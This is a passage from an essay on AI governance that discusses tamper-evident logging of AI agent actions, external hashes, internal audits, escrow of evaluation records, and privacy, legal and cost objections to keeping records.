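Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a more elaborate system in *Agent Flight Recorder*. It records the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. A typical entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage, compared with 272 bytes for an ordinary log. Ten attempts at each of 500 tasks would produce 5,000 entries, adding about a quarter of a second of computing and 2.6 megabytes of storage. The model's full answers would need more space, but the company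 has to store those with any kind of log. Most of these measurements used simulated work, and the only real examples contained 38 actions in total.

In their tests, a simple chain missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The system detects these changes by sealing entries in batches of 100, with one hash per batch. The batches also let a company prove that one entry is genuine by revealing about seven other hashes and none of the other 99 entries.

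A company could keep two complete logs and show a different one to each inspector, as Creusot Forge did with some of its test reports. Neither the chain nor the batches can expose this, because each log is internally consistent. In the tests, only the hash held outside the company revealed the second version.

Bindschaedler and colleagues put the outside hashes on a public blockchain, a shared database that no single organisation controls. They estimated that 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They recommend this for organisations that have not agreed on a third party to trust. Where the two sides have agreed on an auditor, they think a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper. A timestamping service should be enough for most AI developers, since the law usually decides who their regulator is.

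None of these figures includes the time people spend explaining their decisions, which is probably the largest cost. Nobody seems to have measured it.

### What the log can't do

A chain protects only the records that someone enters in it. At Boeing, nobody wrote a removal record for the door plug, so even a perfect log of the factory's paperwork would have had the same gap. An AI engineer could run a test five times on her own machine and log only the run with the lowest score. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee completeness. A company can make such gaps easier to find by logging each planned test before it starts, so that a missing result stands out, and by comparing the log with records of computer use.

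The log also can't show that an entry is true. Nakrani assumes that people record events honestly. If Mistras had put its false calibration certificates into a tamper-evident log on the day it made them, the log would have preserved them, and a later reader might have trusted them more. To catch a false entry, a checker needs independent evidence, such as a second laboratory's result or a rerun of the test.

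A hash also can't restore a file. If the company deletes its only copy of the model's answers, the auditor's hash proves that a log existed but not what was in it. Customers of Neptune, an experiment tracker that shut down, would have been in that position if they had kept the hashes but missed the deadline for exporting their data. The company needs at least one full copy stored where a mistake, bankruptcy or employee that destroys the original can't affect it.

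### Who should look after the records?

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers set up internal audit teams that report to the board rather than to the managers whose work they check. An audit could cover the models, the systems around them such as logging and access controls, or how managers make decisions. To check records, an auditor could pick several published safety claims and ask for the log, the exact checkpoint and the sign-off behind each.

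Timing is a problem for audits because major models come out about every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. A yearly audit would cover about three releases, and some of the people who tested the first one might have left. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking different things at different intervals, since findings about a model go out of date much faster than findings about a board. They also found little evidence that outside checks of AI developers currently cover company-wide management.

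An internal audit team belongs to the company, so a buyer can disband it and a bankrupt company can't pay it. Gomez and colleagues also consider a mixed arrangement in which a chief auditor inside the company works with outside specialists. This arrangement would also help preserve records in a sale if the specialists kept their own copies of what they checked.

Outside custody would protect the files themselves. The developer would regularly send an encrypted copy of its evaluation logs to an independent custodian, which would release it only in agreed situations, such as a regulator's order or a bankruptcy. Software buyers already use a similar arrangement, called escrow, to get a supplier's source code if the supplier fails. The developer should pay for the full period in advance, because it will stop paying if it goes bankrupt. Someone other than the developer must also hold the decryption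 key, or the custodian will be left with files that nobody can open. The custodian could close too, so the contract should name a replacement.

A buyer could also check the records before a merger closes. Suppose a developer has published 60 safety claims and has lost the evidence for six of them. A reviewer who traced ten randomly chosen claims to their evidence would miss all six about 32 per cent of the time. With so few claims, it makes more sense to trace them all. If the two companies compete, an independent reviewer could do this and tell the buyer only which claims had complete evidence.

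Such a check would not have covered Anthropic's hiring of Humanloop's founders, because Anthropic did not buy the company. A rule to protect records should therefore also apply when a developer closes a product or loses most of the team that tested it.

When an employee is about to leave, the company could ask a colleague to rerun one of her tests from the log while she is still there to answer questions. Every question he has to ask points to something missing from the log. The company should also move her files and accounts to a shared owner before closing her login. Neither step works if she leaves without notice, so she needs to log the reasons for unusual choices, such as leaving 12 tasks out of a test, when she makes those choices.

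### Arguments against keeping more

Privacy is the strongest objection to keeping users' chats. People may have a legal right to have their data erased, and data-protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

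A company can encrypt stored chats, put only their hashes in the log, and destroy the key when it has to erase a chat. Erasing one person's chat is harder in the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, because each batch has a master key that can recreate the keys to all its entries. The company has to destroy or replace that master key while making sure it can still read the other entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys would satisfy the GDPR in every case. Privacy is a much weaker objection to keeping logs of dangerous-capability tests, because staff or contractors usually write the questions and the logs contain little personal data.

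Those logs may contain trade secrets or instructions that could help someone build a weapon. A hash held outside the company reveals neither, but a full copy held by a custodian creates another target for thieves, even if encrypted. For the most dangerous answers, a second copy in a separate secure facility under the company's control may be the better compromise, although it gives less protection against a dishonest owner.

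Lawyers may also advise a company to keep fewer records, because a plaintiff can demand whatever it has kept. The EU's time limits strengthen that advice. For the systems that the AI Office supervises, the office can no longer impose fines once five years have passed since an infringement ended, but the company may have to keep the documents for ten years and may come to see them mainly as a risk in private lawsuits. Deleting records has its own legal risks, as OpenAI's long court dispute over its book datasets shows, but a company that never writes anything down avoids the risks of both keeping and deleting. A voluntary scheme would therefore put the most careful developers at a disadvantage. A legal duty on all developers would be fairer, and it could specify what they must write down and how long they must keep it.

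Storage cost is a weaker objection. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes. Keeping it for ten years would cost about $4,800, at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. Keeping 1,000 training checkpoints would cost $4.8 million. It is therefore reasonable to keep every released model and every checkpoint used to support a safety claim, and to delete most of the others.

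Finally, developers can fairly object that some rules made for reactors and pipelines don't suit a product they may replace within a year. A chatbot doesn't need a 40-year inspection plan, and a long form for every small change would probably fail as Boeing's 50-page procedure did. But after a developer withdraws an open model, people who have downloaded it can run it for as long as they like, and a developer may build its next model from an old one. The records should last as long as anyone relies on the model or on a safety claim about it, just as a pipe's records should be kept until the pipe is out of service.
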